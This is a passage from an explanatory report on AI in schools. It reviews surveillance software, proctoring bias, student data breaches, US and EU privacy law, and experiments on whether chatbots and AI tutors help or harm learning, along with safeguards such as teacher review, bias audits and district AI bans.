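For that to work, students have to know they are being watched. When Durham tried out Gaggle, a teacher promised students confidentiality for an assignment about mental health, but an alert then revealed something private that one of them had disclosed. A classmate said that nobody in the room, including the teacher, had known about the software. Secret monitoring may get more honest writing for a while, but students who discover it have good reason to distrust later promises of confidentiality.

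### Cameras in online exams

Remote proctoring software watches students through their webcams while they take an exam at home. It typically checks that a face is visible, listens for voices and flags unusual movement for an instructor to review. A student can't easily refuse if the exam counts towards her degree.

A 2022 study by Deborah Yoder-Himes and colleagues at an American university found that one such program was more likely to flag students with darker skin for possible cheating. Flag rates did not differ between men and women overall, but women with the darkest skin were by far the most likely to be flagged. One likely cause is that face detection often works less well on dark skin, so the software may register a student as absent or moving when she is sitting still. The study tested one product at one university, and companies may since have improved their face detection. A university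 could check its own software by comparing how often it flags students with different skin tones before anyone acts on the flags.

It isn't clear that proctoring software catches many cheats. In a 2021 experiment at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, Laura Bergmans and colleagues asked six of 30 volunteers to cheat in an exam monitored by Proctorio. The software flagged none of the six, and a human reviewer caught one. Six cheats are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, but a high rate would be unlikely to produce this result. Proctoring might still deter cheating if students believe that it works.

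Some universities also made students scan their rooms with a camera before starting an exam. In 2022 a federal judge ruled that Cleveland State University had violated a student's constitutional rights by scanning his bedroom this way.

### Leaks and breaches

Students who trust their school with their data also have to trust the companies that hold it. In December 2024 a hacker used a stolen login to copy records from PowerSchool, whose software stores student records for thousands of schools. American prosecutors later said the stolen data covered more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers. The records included names and addresses and, for some people, Social Security numbers and medical information. PowerSchool paid a ransom, but in 2025 someone used the data to try to extort money from school districts.

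The breach shows how many children a single stolen login can affect when one company serves so many schools. It did not depend on AI, since schools would need to keep student records anyway.

The leak in Vancouver was much smaller but more closely tied to AI. When reporters from the Seattle Times and the Associated Press asked the district what kind of content Gaggle flagged, the district accidentally gave them links to almost 3,500 documents, which included students' names and had no password protection. Students had written about suicide, eating disorders and heartbreak, and some documents contained role-play sessions with AI chatbots.

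The software had searched everything students typed and saved screenshots of what looked most troubling. Without monitoring, nobody would have gathered these diary entries in one place. Gaggle now requires a login to see a screenshot after 72 hours. It says the links must stay open until then so that staff who get an alert on their phones at night can respond quickly. A shorter period would reduce the risk of a leak, but it might also delay help.

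### What American law requires

Two federal laws provide most of the privacy protection for students in the United States, and neither gives families a general right to refuse educational software. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), from 1974, applies to schools that receive federal money. It lets parents see their child's education records and ask for corrections. These rights pass to the student when she turns 18 or goes to college. FERPA also limits who a school may share the records with, but as Hurkadli and Stewart point out, it doesn't regulate how schools collect data.

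A school normally needs written consent to disclose identifiable records, but the exceptions are large. It can share them with "school officials" who have a legitimate educational interest. A software company can count as a school official if it does work the school would otherwise do itself and the school controls how it uses the records. Schools can also disclose records in a health or safety emergency or under a subpoena. Some data, such as video of a corridor or a log of how long a student stayed on a page, may not be education records.

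Student data can be used for purposes outside education. Ray and Boitey describe a Florida school district that shared grades and attendance with the local police, who used them to list potential future criminals. The school board ended the agreement after a campaign by 30 organisations.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies to companies that collect data online from children under 13, so it wouldn't protect Dana, who is 16. Companies need a parent's verifiable consent, and parents can later withdraw it and have the data deleted. A recording of a child's voice counts as personal information, so the law covers reading tutors like Amira.

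The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, has long allowed a school to consent in place of parents if the company uses the data only for the school's educational purposes. A teacher could hardly run a lesson if every family had to approve each of 48 tools, but when the school consents, a parent may never hear about a tool or have the chance to refuse it. The school's consent does not cover advertising. In 2023 the FTC took action against the learning platform Edmodo for using children's data to target advertisements and for leaving it to schools to obtain parents' consent.

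States have filled some of the gaps. California bans educational technology companies from selling students' data or using it for targeted advertising, and at least 20 other states have similar laws. Minnesota restricts schools and companies from tracking what students do on school devices, except in cases such as an imminent threat.

Public school students can also challenge monitoring under the Constitution. Nine current and former students sued the Lawrence, Kansas, school district in August 2025, arguing that Gaggle's monitoring violated their rights to free speech and freedom from unreasonable searches. Several were student journalists whose unpublished work the district could read. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle* reports that the district let its Gaggle contract lapse that summer. The newspaper later reported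 that the district had switched to a similar program without a school board vote. The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs* reports that the judge dismissed the claims against the school board and two administrators but allowed both constitutional claims against the district to continue. A ruling on those claims could matter well beyond Kansas because so many districts use this kind of software.

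### Consent under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers people of all ages and regulates the collection of personal data as well as its disclosure. A school or company must have a legal basis for using the data, tell people what it collects and why, and collect no more than it needs. It must also assess the risks before using data in ways likely to pose a high risk.

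Consent is only one possible legal basis. State schools usually rely on another, which is that they need the data to carry out a public task such as teaching. A family can object, but the school doesn't have to ask permission first. If an online service relies on a child's own consent, the child must be at least 16, though countries can lower this limit to as low as 13. Below the limit, a parent has to agree.

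The GDPR also sets stricter conditions for biometric data that identify a person, such as a face template. In 2019 Sweden's data protection authority fined the municipality of Skellefteå 200,000 kronor because a school had used facial recognition to record the attendance of 22 students for three weeks. The school had asked for consent, but the authority decided that this consent was invalid because students depend on their school and cannot freely refuse. It also decided that the school could have taken attendance in a less intrusive way. The EU's separate AI Act bans most emotion recognition in schools.

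## Does AI help leave learners in charge of their own learning?

Students who watched videos of AI sensing worried most about having no choice over the technology. But a student who is happy to use an AI system can still lose control over her course of study, or finish the course unable to do the work alone. Researchers study control mostly by asking students and teachers what they want to decide.

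### Four decisions that students and AI can share

Older research usually treated control over educational software as a single scale, from a program that picks every exercise to a student who picks her own. *Multidimensional student agency in learning with AI* (Vincoli, Scholz and Nagashima, 2025) divides control into four decisions: what to study, when to get help, what data to share and whom to work with. The table adapts examples from *I Think I Would Rather Decide What to Do* (2026), by the same researchers.

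| Decision | The student decides | The AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| What to study | She returns to problems she has already practised | It sets a hard problem based on its estimate of what she knows |
| When to get help | She asks for a hint | It steps in after several wrong answers in a row |
| What data to give | She keeps her results from her teacher | It sends them to the teacher without telling her |
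| Whom to work with | She picks a partner | It forms groups based on students' results |

A student can keep one of these decisions and hand over another. When Dana uses a chatbot at home, she decides what to ask and when, but has much less control over what the company does with her messages. The class forum's software assigned her to a group.

Giving students more control doesn't always mean they learn more. Vincoli and colleagues report that some studies found students learned more when they had more choice, while others found they learned more when they had less, even though they were less engaged. *Balancing Teacher and Student Agency* (2026), a study of software that pairs students up during lessons, concludes from earlier research that neither full learner control nor full instructor control is best in every case.

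The framework also leaves out who does the work. Dana could make all four decisions herself and still have the chatbot write her essay.

### What students and teachers want to decide

In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Nagashima, Siegrist and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 students aged 12 to 18 and 15 teachers in Germany. For each of the four decisions, each participant saw one storyboard in which the student had full control and one in which the AI did. Every storyboard had both a good and a bad ending, to avoid pushing participants towards either view. The researchers sorted the comments into 438 narrow themes and found 55 pairs of student and teacher themes on the same topic. Some pairs agreed and others conflicted.

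Students generally trusted their teachers more than AI because a teacher knows them as people, but many teachers feared that students would trust AI more. One teacher thought students might more readily accept groups chosen by a computer, since they suspect teachers of separating troublemakers. If these teachers are wrong, they may hold back help that students would rather get from them than from AI.

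Students wanted to decide who saw their results. They would share them with their teacher to get help, but not with classmates or parents. Teachers wanted access to everyone's data, and one expected that the weakest students would be the ones to opt out, giving the teacher a misleading picture of the class. Another asked, "To what extent is teaching and learning a democratic process?" A third thought students might feel less pressure if they weren't told that the system alerted their teacher.

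Teachers and students also differed about social contact. Teachers worried that screens would reduce conversation in class, a concern students did not mention. Neither thought AI could understand friendships and moods, but students mainly wanted to work with people they liked, while teachers also worried about groups in which some members did nothing.

They did agree that some students would choose tasks that were too easy and that a teacher should be able to overrule the AI. According to Vincoli and colleagues, students guarded their data most closely and were most willing to give up the choice of what to study. Their paper uses the same 16 students, so it doesn't add a second sample.

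Sixteen students are enough to show that these disagreements exist, but not how common they are. The participants were volunteers, and most of the German students and teachers had not used such systems in class, so they were reacting to drawings of something unfamiliar. The stories were about tutoring systems, not chatbots. Two teachers taught only children younger than any of the students. The matching also left out any student theme that didn't match a teacher theme, so the comparison could miss a concern that only students had.

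### After the AI is gone

In 2024 Ali Darvishi and colleagues reported an early test of whether students learn from AI help or only rely on it. In the experiment, 1,625 students in ten courses wrote feedback on each other's work. For four weeks, software prompted them to improve comments that were too vague. For the next four weeks, some kept the prompts, some lost them, some got a checklist instead and some got both. Students tended to rely on the prompts without learning from them. The checklist helped those who had lost the prompts, but less than the prompts had. But every student had the prompts at first, so the experiment can't show whether those who lost them ended up worse than if they had never had them.

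*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, including some who never had AI. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, the students practised, and then they took a closed-book exam on very similar problems. Only the practice differed between classes. Some classes had just their books and notes, some also had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and the rest also had a version that held the correct solutions and gave hints without revealing the answer.

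The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the hint version raised them by 127%. But in the exam, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books. An early draft, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that the books-only group averaged 32 out of 100 in the exam, and that the ordinary chatbot lowered this by about 5 points, with a plausible range of roughly 1 to 10. The hint version largely removed this harm, but despite the higher practice scores, it brought no measurable gain in the exam over using only books.

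This chatbot got only half its maths answers right, but its mistakes probably don't explain much of the harm. On problems that the chatbot often got wrong, students' practice scores fell sharply, but their scores on the matching exam problems fell much less. The most common message students sent was "What is the answer?" Bastani and colleagues conclude that the main cause of the harm was students using the chatbot as a crutch.

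*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss in adults after only 10 to 15 minutes. Its three randomised experiments included 1,222 people recruited online. Some participants solved problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar and others worked without it, and then everyone had three problems to solve alone. The researchers had given the AI each solution in advance, so a participant could get it by typing "answer?"

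In the first experiment, on fractions, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for the others. The real gap is probably smaller. The researchers excluded people who had solved very few of the earlier problems, but someone weak at fractions could pass this check by copying from the AI. The second experiment fixed this by testing people beforehand, and the gap shrank, with 71% for AI users and 77% for the others. In the third, on reading comprehension, AI users scored 76% and the others 89%.

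People who had used AI also skipped more of the final problems, though in the second experiment the difference (10% versus 7%) was not statistically significant. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people think a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Some participants may have skipped problems out of annoyance, because they lost access to the AI without warning and their pay didn't depend on their answers, which gave them less reason to keep trying than a student facing an exam.

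### Experiments that found gains

AI doesn't always leave learners worse off. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. The researchers allowed AI in half the rooms and banned it in the others. On a test taken straight afterwards without AI, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 standard deviations). On a surprise test a week later, they were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 standard deviations, p = 0.068).

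Both results are somewhat uncertain. Students who had been allowed AI were more likely to break the rules of the first test. Leaving out those who later admitted it cuts the gain on that test to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second test, but its result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The next table compares the main results. Each figure is the average score on problems or questions that people answered without AI.

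| What people learned or practised | With AI beforehand | Without AI beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| School maths, ordinary chatbot | 27% | 32% |
| School maths, hint version | 32% | 32% |
| Fractions (second experiment) | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |
| New topic, tested the same day | 64% | 56% |
| New topic, tested a week later | 54% | 50% |

One likely reason the results conflict is that the AI replaced different kinds of work. In the maths and fractions experiments, the AI could do the same tasks that were later tested, so students who copied answers missed the practice they needed. In the experiment on new topics, the AI could write the essay, but the test covered facts and concepts, and students with AI spent a larger share of their time reading and searching. This explanation fits an experiment cited in *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026), in which programmers who had AI help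 while learning an unfamiliar code library did worse on a later quiz.

How people used the AI probably also matters. In the second fractions experiment, the 61% who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems alone. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Among the undergraduates, those who had AI do their writing handed in much better essays than students without AI, but their advantage was gone a week later. They were only 9% of the students who used AI, probably six or seven people. In both studies people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have done better because they were more motivated.

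Better evidence comes from experiments that give people the same tool and randomly steer them towards one way of using it. Contractor and Reyes found six of these. In four, including the Turkish one, steering students away from having the AI do the work raised their later test scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. In the other two, it made no clear difference. In one of those, written guidance led students to paste questions into the chatbot less but didn't improve their exam results.

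AI tutors built for teaching tend to do well. *AI to Learn 2.0* also describes a physics tutor, designed for particular lessons, whose students scored higher on an immediate test than classmates taught through active learning. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned 2,383 students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or neither, and found that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains on practice versions of the GRE, a graduate admissions exam. In the British trial of LearnLM, where human tutors checked the AI's messages, students solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% after help from human tutors alone (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*). That trial had only 165 students, so the difference may be due to chance.

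Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). The average covers very different tools, so a student can't assume it applies to the chatbot she uses.

Most of these experiments also fixed how long people studied, but at home a student can use AI to finish sooner. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues, who followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After students took up AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. The loss was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest, and AI users who spent as long on homework as other students scored equally well in exams, according to Contractor and Reyes. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed millions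 of interactions on a commercial maths platform and also found that, after ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems and learned less from them. Neither study assigned AI at random, but both cover years of ordinary schoolwork, which no experiment here does.

Very little is known about how long the effects last. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, and so did Bastani and colleagues. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), an experiment with adults, found that some of the benefit remained immediately after the researchers took the AI away, with no sign of harm. The paper avoids the word "learning" because the follow-up was immediate and didn't require people to use the same skills on a new task. By contrast, Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework did worse for some time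 afterwards.

### Does depending on AI violate autonomy?

Some critics argue that AI undermines autonomy because students come to depend on it. *Tools or crutches* (Balzan et al., 2026) proposes treating autonomy as a budget that people and tools share, so that teachers can see what a student gives up when a tool takes something over.

Dependence by itself can't be the problem with AI, because students depend on teachers and calculators too, and hardly anyone thinks that this violates their autonomy. A student who relies on a teacher to explain algebra is still in charge of her own learning, and may be more so afterwards. A calculator does the arithmetic in a statistics lesson so that the student can think about statistics. The critic therefore has to say what makes AI different. AI might steer students without their knowledge, students might have no real option to refuse it, or they might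 lose the skill that the lesson is meant to teach.

### Steering that students can't see

Some chatbots steer learners with hidden instructions. In the Turkish experiment, students never saw the instructions for how the chatbot should treat them. Companies also write instructions for their chatbots that users usually can't read.

But in that experiment the hidden instructions protected learning. Teachers also steer students without explaining everything they do, for instance by choosing an example that will expose a common mistake. A reasonable test is whether the student would accept the steering if she knew about it. Many students probably would accept a chatbot that holds back answers. *From Substitution to Scaffolding* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) analysed 49 essays on AI and learning by students at three Swiss schools, with a median age of 17. In 26 essays, the student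 described AI that supports thinking, for example by asking questions or giving feedback without the solution. But these were school essays, so some students may have written what they thought a teacher wanted to read.

A chatbot that encouraged Dana to keep chatting because the company profits from it would fail the same test. None of the experiments in this section looked for such steering, so this part of the argument rests more on what companies could do than on evidence of what they have done to students. Dana and her school can also ask her teacher why he chose an exercise, but they can't easily get an answer from the company.

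### Pressure to keep up with classmates

Even when nobody forces students to use a chatbot, those who refuse may get lower marks if their classmates use one. Tench and colleagues report that students felt pressure to use AI to keep up. One said they had never intended to cheat, but "now it feels like I have to". In one of the student essays that Favero and colleagues studied, the writer said that people under stress slip into using AI if they "believe they don't have another option".

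The experiments show that this pressure can have a real basis. In the Turkish experiment, both the practice and the exam counted towards students' final grades. On average, the ordinary chatbot raised the practice score by about 14 points out of 100 and lowered the exam score by about 5. If a teacher weighted the two equally, a student with the chatbot would finish about four points ahead of a similar student without it, despite having learned less. The student without it would finish ahead only if the exam counted more than two and a half times as much as the practice.

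If everyone in a class used a chatbot, nobody would gain an advantage and they would all learn less. Even students who understood this would have a reason to use it, because giving it up alone would only lower their own grades. Calculators create the same pressure if some students bring them to an arithmetic test, but schools can't see chatbot use at home the way they can see a calculator on a desk.

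We don't know how many students feel this pressure, and a student who wants to use AI anyway may find it convenient to blame her classmates. The pressure should be weak when homework doesn't count towards a grade, and students may even feel pressure not to use AI when teachers mark down work that sounds like AI.

### Losing the skill being taught

The experiments that measured learning after AI was taken away give this part of the argument the most support. They also show that it applies only to some uses of AI, since students who got hints lost little or nothing, and some students who used AI learned more.

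A calculator can do the same harm. It is useful in a statistics lesson but defeats the purpose of a lesson on long division. AI differs mainly in that it can do the central task of nearly any lesson, including weighing the causes of the French Revolution, so the student has to keep deciding which part of the work to do herself.

Most of the experiments show students failing to gain a skill, not losing one they had. There is less evidence that people lose skills. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites a study of colonoscopies done without AI, in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their hospitals introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. Other things may also have changed over that period. Failing to gain a skill could be worse for a student than partly losing one is for a doctor, because later lessons build on earlier ones. Liu and colleagues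 make this point about fractions, which students need for algebra.

An autonomous person can choose to leave a skill to a machine, as long as she knows what she is giving up. An adult who never wants to do long division again still has control of her life. But students often don't know what they are giving up. In the Turkish experiment, those who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those who had used the hint version wrongly believed that they had done better in the exam.

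Experience with AI may sometimes correct such beliefs. Contractor and Reyes asked students how much AI had changed, or would have changed, their score on the later test. Students who had not been allowed to use AI thought it would have added 25.5 percentage points, while those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.0. The measured gain was 3.9. The Turkish students still misjudged their chatbot's effect after up to four sessions, perhaps because students who practise with AI never see how they would have done without it.

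## Which safeguards work, and what does each cost?

Students often can't tell whether AI is helping them learn, and they may never see the risk scores that counsellors read about them, so schools and governments have to provide some of the protection. Most of their safeguards help with one concern but make another somewhat worse, and researchers have tested few of them in classrooms.

### Having a teacher check the AI

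A common safeguard for AI grading is to have a teacher review each grade before it counts. This should protect fairness between groups and give students a reason to trust the result, but only if teachers notice and correct wrong grades.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, a list showing which of the five answers were right, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. The others saw an exercise with only one right answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too generous. The researchers told about half the teachers that a colleague had suggested the 5, and the rest that an AI system had. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

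When the suggested mark was too harsh, a teacher who left it unchanged would be 3 points away from the fair mark. On average, teachers ended up 1.39 points away when they thought the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.59 points away when they thought it came from an AI. The paper's headline figure, that the AI label made the gap 22% larger, comes from a regression estimate of 0.30 points. The plain averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. When the suggested mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

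The errors that remained under both labels seem more worrying than the difference between the labels. Teachers could have worked out the correct mark of 8 by counting the right answers, yet their marks were still, on average, about half as far from it as the suggested mark was. An essay has no list of right answers to count, so mistakes in its grade should be harder to spot. However, every teacher saw a suggested mark, so the experiment can't measure how much the suggestion influenced them. Some might have given a 7 without it. They also had less reason to be careful than with a real student.

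Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the label's effect to teachers' views of the AI's ability, since teachers who rated it as more able left more of the harsh mark in place. But on average, teachers rated the source lower when it was labelled as AI, so a high opinion of AI can't easily explain why the label made them more deferential overall.

A registered experiment, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, could fill part of this gap. It includes teachers who see no AI suggestion, and it varies whether the suggestion is right, so it can measure calibrated reliance.

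Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of feedback with 354 students in an introductory economics course. Students got feedback that teaching assistants had prepared with AI help on one essay, and feedback from the assistants alone on the other. According to the University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them*, 11 assistants took part and made the final decisions. Students revised their essays better after the AI-assisted feedback, with an effect size of about 0.5. No group received unchecked AI feedback, so the trial doesn't show how much the checking contributed.

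Teachers tend to say they are good at checking. One engineering teacher in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) called AI graders "a kind of new TA" and still made the final decisions. Teachers may well be good at checking, but the Greek teachers also made the final decisions, and many of the errors remained.

Teachers could instead mark some of the work before they look at the AI's grades. This would help a school judge the tool, but it wouldn't protect every student. If the AI graded 9 of 90 drafts wrongly and Dana's teacher marked 9 randomly chosen drafts, there would be a 37% chance that the teacher's sample included none of the misgraded ones.

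Checking can also reduce students' social privacy, because a teacher can only correct what she can see. If a tutoring program alerts her whenever a student may need help, she learns who is struggling. That seemed to cause much of the anxiety in the sensing study. A school can limit this loss of privacy by having teachers check grades and comments with names removed, and by letting students decide when to call a teacher over during practice.

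### Leaving out who the student is

In Tan and colleagues' audit, LLMs gave different comments on the same essay when the instructions described the student as Black or as an English language learner. A teacher can prevent this by leaving out the description, which also helps privacy because the chatbot company receives less personal information.

It doesn't hide everything, because Dana's essay might mention her church or the country her parents left. Her writing style may also reveal her first language. In the grading study that altered the style of answers, the models still took off marks for style when told to ignore it.

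Leaving out the description of the student can also make the help worse. A student who started learning English last year may get comments she can't read, and a student with dyslexia may get a page of spelling corrections. One of the European Commission's examples of educational AI is a learning companion that changes the text size, pace and format for students with dyslexia or ADHD, which it couldn't do without information about their needs.

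A teacher could describe what a student needs without naming the student's group, for instance by asking the chatbot for short sentences and no more than two points about grammar. The counselling audit gives this some support, since labels had less influence when the models also had concrete facts about the student. But the audit added facts to labels rather than replacing labels with needs, and it didn't involve feedback on essays.

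### Bias audits

An audit that uses invented students needs no personal data, but a school has to know which groups its real students belong to in order to find out whether its own system makes more mistakes about some groups than others.

Privacy rules make it difficult to check AI systems for bias. The GDPR forbids organisations from using sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health, unless an exception applies. One exception already let companies that make high-risk AI systems use such data to find and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, extended it to organisations that use those systems, which could include schools, when strictly necessary.

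To use the new exception, a school must first establish that artificial or anonymised data wouldn't be enough. It must also limit who can see the data, avoid sharing them with other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. These protections are sensible, but they could make it hard to bring in an outside researcher, and a school that wants to check next year's version of the software may have to collect the data again. The exception also doesn't require anyone to look for bias.

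Most schools are also too small to learn much from their own records. Suppose an AI detector wrongly flags 2% of honest essays by native speakers and 4% of those by students writing in a second language. An auditor would need about 1,100 honest essays from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A school with 30 second-language writers would need 37 essays from each of them. Several schools could pool their records, but then more people would handle the sensitive data.

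Publishing results for a very small group can also expose its members. If a school reports the error rate for its three non-binary students, their classmates may be able to work out who was flagged.

Audits are good at finding bias, but finding it doesn't correct it, as McConvey and colleagues' attempts to adjust a college's risk scores showed.

### Consent and the right to opt out

Consent addresses the main concern of students in the sensing study. It also protects privacy if refusing stops data collection. But students have little choice if they would lose a lot by refusing, even when the consent form has a "no" box.

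How much a student loses by refusing AI depends on how much the course relies on it. If a chatbot gives all the feedback between lessons, a student who refuses it gets none until the final grade. If software forms the discussion groups, she may have to work alone. Even when using a chatbot at home seems optional, a student who refuses can end up with lower marks than classmates who use one.

An opt-out is more meaningful if the student gets equivalent help, loses no marks and doesn't have to explain herself to the person who grades her. That can mean more work for the teacher, who may have to prepare and mark two versions of an exercise. The student's choice may not stay private either, since classmates will notice if only one student has a paper worksheet.

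Opting out can also affect the students who stay in. One of the German teachers interviewed by Nagashima and colleagues expected the weakest students to withhold their data. Suppose 20 students in a year group of 100 are struggling, and half of them opt out of a dashboard, along with 5% of the others. The dashboard then covers 86 students, 10 of whom are struggling. A teacher would see 12% of students struggling instead of 20%, and might decide the class is ready to move on.

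No trial seems to have compared ways of asking for consent in schools and measured who refuses or what happens to those who do, so the case for a real opt-out rests mostly on principle and on what students say they want. Schools have a stronger reason to ask before collecting sensitive data than to let students refuse any exercise that uses software, because schools have always required some work that students wouldn't choose.

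### AI literacy lessons and classroom rules

AI literacy lessons are meant to help students judge when to rely on AI by teaching them when it is likely to be wrong. Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru tested a very short lesson in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance*. High school students solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Some students first read a text about how ChatGPT works and its limits. The text didn't significantly reduce how often they accepted wrong suggestions, but it made them ignore more of the right ones.

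The on-screen warning in Tao and colleagues' writing experiment didn't stop students from accepting many flawed suggestions. A warning worked better in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment outside education in which participants classified samples with help from a biased AI. Participants who had received a warning about errors picked up less of the AI's bias. Afterwards, 93% of them said they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of those who hadn't received one. Perhaps a warning helps more when people can check the AI's answer against the sample in front of them.

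Having to write a reason for each decision did help in that experiment, so changing the task may work better than telling students to be careful, although it takes more of their time. A term-long course might do more than a single text, but the evidence on lessons so far comes mainly from short experiments.

Classroom rules that students help to write are meant to reduce suspicion between students and teachers by settling in advance what counts as cheating and by requiring the teacher to say how she uses AI too. Such rules are needed because few American students have had guidance from their school on when they may use AI. But no published trial seems to have compared trust, cheating or false accusations in classes with and without them.

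A class might agree to ban all AI without realising that one student relies on it to read text aloud or translate. She would have to break the rule or tell everyone why she needs an exception. A teacher could avoid this by agreeing exceptions privately before the discussion. Students also cannot easily negotiate freely with the person who grades them, so their agreement may partly reflect what they think the teacher wants.

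### Bans in New York and Los Angeles

The two largest school districts in the United States restricted AI in the first days of September 2026. New York City imposed a one-year pause on student use through eighth grade, which covers about 600,000 children, or two-thirds of its students (Gould, 2026, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*). High school students may still use AI in limited ways, such as learning about AI itself. The district exempted assistive technology for students with disabilities and those learning English.

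New York also limited how teachers may use AI. Taitt reports in *No AI until high school* that teachers can use approved tools to plan lessons, translate material and draft messages, but not to grade work, monitor behaviour, counsel students in crisis or write special education plans. This part of the policy has received less attention, but it directly addresses several of the fairness and privacy problems.

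The Los Angeles school district blocked all generative AI tools on student laptops and tablets. Dale (2026) reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that the announcement surprised parents and even the school board. Whether or not the block was justified, the district might have done better to consult families first if it wants them to trust its decisions about AI.

Both districts had tried similar restrictions before. Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York blocked it the next month. By the following August, New York's chancellor had decided to "embrace" it and Los Angeles was considering looser rules (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*).

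Supporters of the new restrictions argue that many AI products have doubtful academic value and encourage students to rely on technology instead of thinking. Michael Mulgrew, who leads New York's teachers' union, said schools should avoid new products until someone has properly vetted them. The case for this is reasonable, because researchers have done few strong studies of AI tools in American schools. A pause is also easier to reverse than a contract with a company that already holds students' data.

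The main objection to the bans is that they don't apply at home. Ross (2026), in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean for the Future*, points out that students can still open ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude on their own devices. A ban could even leave them with worse tools. A school that allows chatbots can provide one that gives hints instead of answers, like the safer one in the Turkish experiment. If the school bans all chatbots, students who want help at home will probably use an ordinary one.

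The bans may also widen gaps between students. A student whose parents can explain fractions or pay a tutor loses little when her school removes an AI tutor, but a classmate may lose the only help available after school. This harm depends on the AI tutor being good and on the school having provided one.

The clearest experiments showing that AI can harm learning involved high school students and adults, whom New York's pause on AI in the early grades doesn't cover. Younger children may well be more vulnerable, since they know less and find it harder to check an answer, but there is little direct evidence of this. The case for the pause rests mainly on caution. For older students, the evidence better supports restricting AI during practice than removing it from school.

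### The EU's ban on emotion inference

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A school can't avoid the ban by getting consent from students or their parents, because consent is not one of the exceptions.

Accounts of this rule differ because the article doesn't use the Act's defined term, "emotion recognition system". The Act defines this as a system that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about the body or behaviour, such as a face, voice or typing rhythm. The ban itself mentions neither intentions nor biometric data. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* nevertheless apply most of the definition to the ban, extending it to intentions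 and limiting it to inferences from biometric data.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* argues that intentions seem to fall outside the ban. This would matter if, for example, a school used cameras to predict which students intended to drop out. The Commission's guidelines don't bind the courts, so the question is open until a court decides it. The table shows how the Commission would treat some uses in schools.

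| Use | Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Inferring students' interest and attention with emotion recognition | Banned |
| Tracking a student's eyes in an online exam to detect forbidden notes | Not banned, unless the system also infers emotions such as anxiety |
| Inferring emotions from how a student types | Banned |
| Inferring emotions from the words in a text | Not banned |
| A language app with emotion recognition | Banned if the school requires it, but not if a student chooses it outside school |
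| Emotion recognition that assists autistic students | Allowed as a medical use |
| Emotion recognition to detect depression or measure well-being | Banned |

The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so a school can't use it to justify catching cheats or thieves.

Much monitoring still falls outside the ban. On this reading, the ban doesn't cover software that searches students' messages for signs of distress, because the software analyses words, even though a private message may reveal more than a facial expression. Students in the sensing study also said they disliked gaze tracking about as much as emotion detection, so the ban's focus on emotions doesn't match their objections.

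### High-risk uses and the delay to 2027

The AI Act allows other uses of AI in education but classes four of them as high-risk: deciding admissions, evaluating what students have learned, assessing what level of education they should get, and detecting forbidden behaviour during tests. Companies that make systems for these uses will have to manage the risks, check their data for bias, keep technical records and design the systems so that a person can oversee them.

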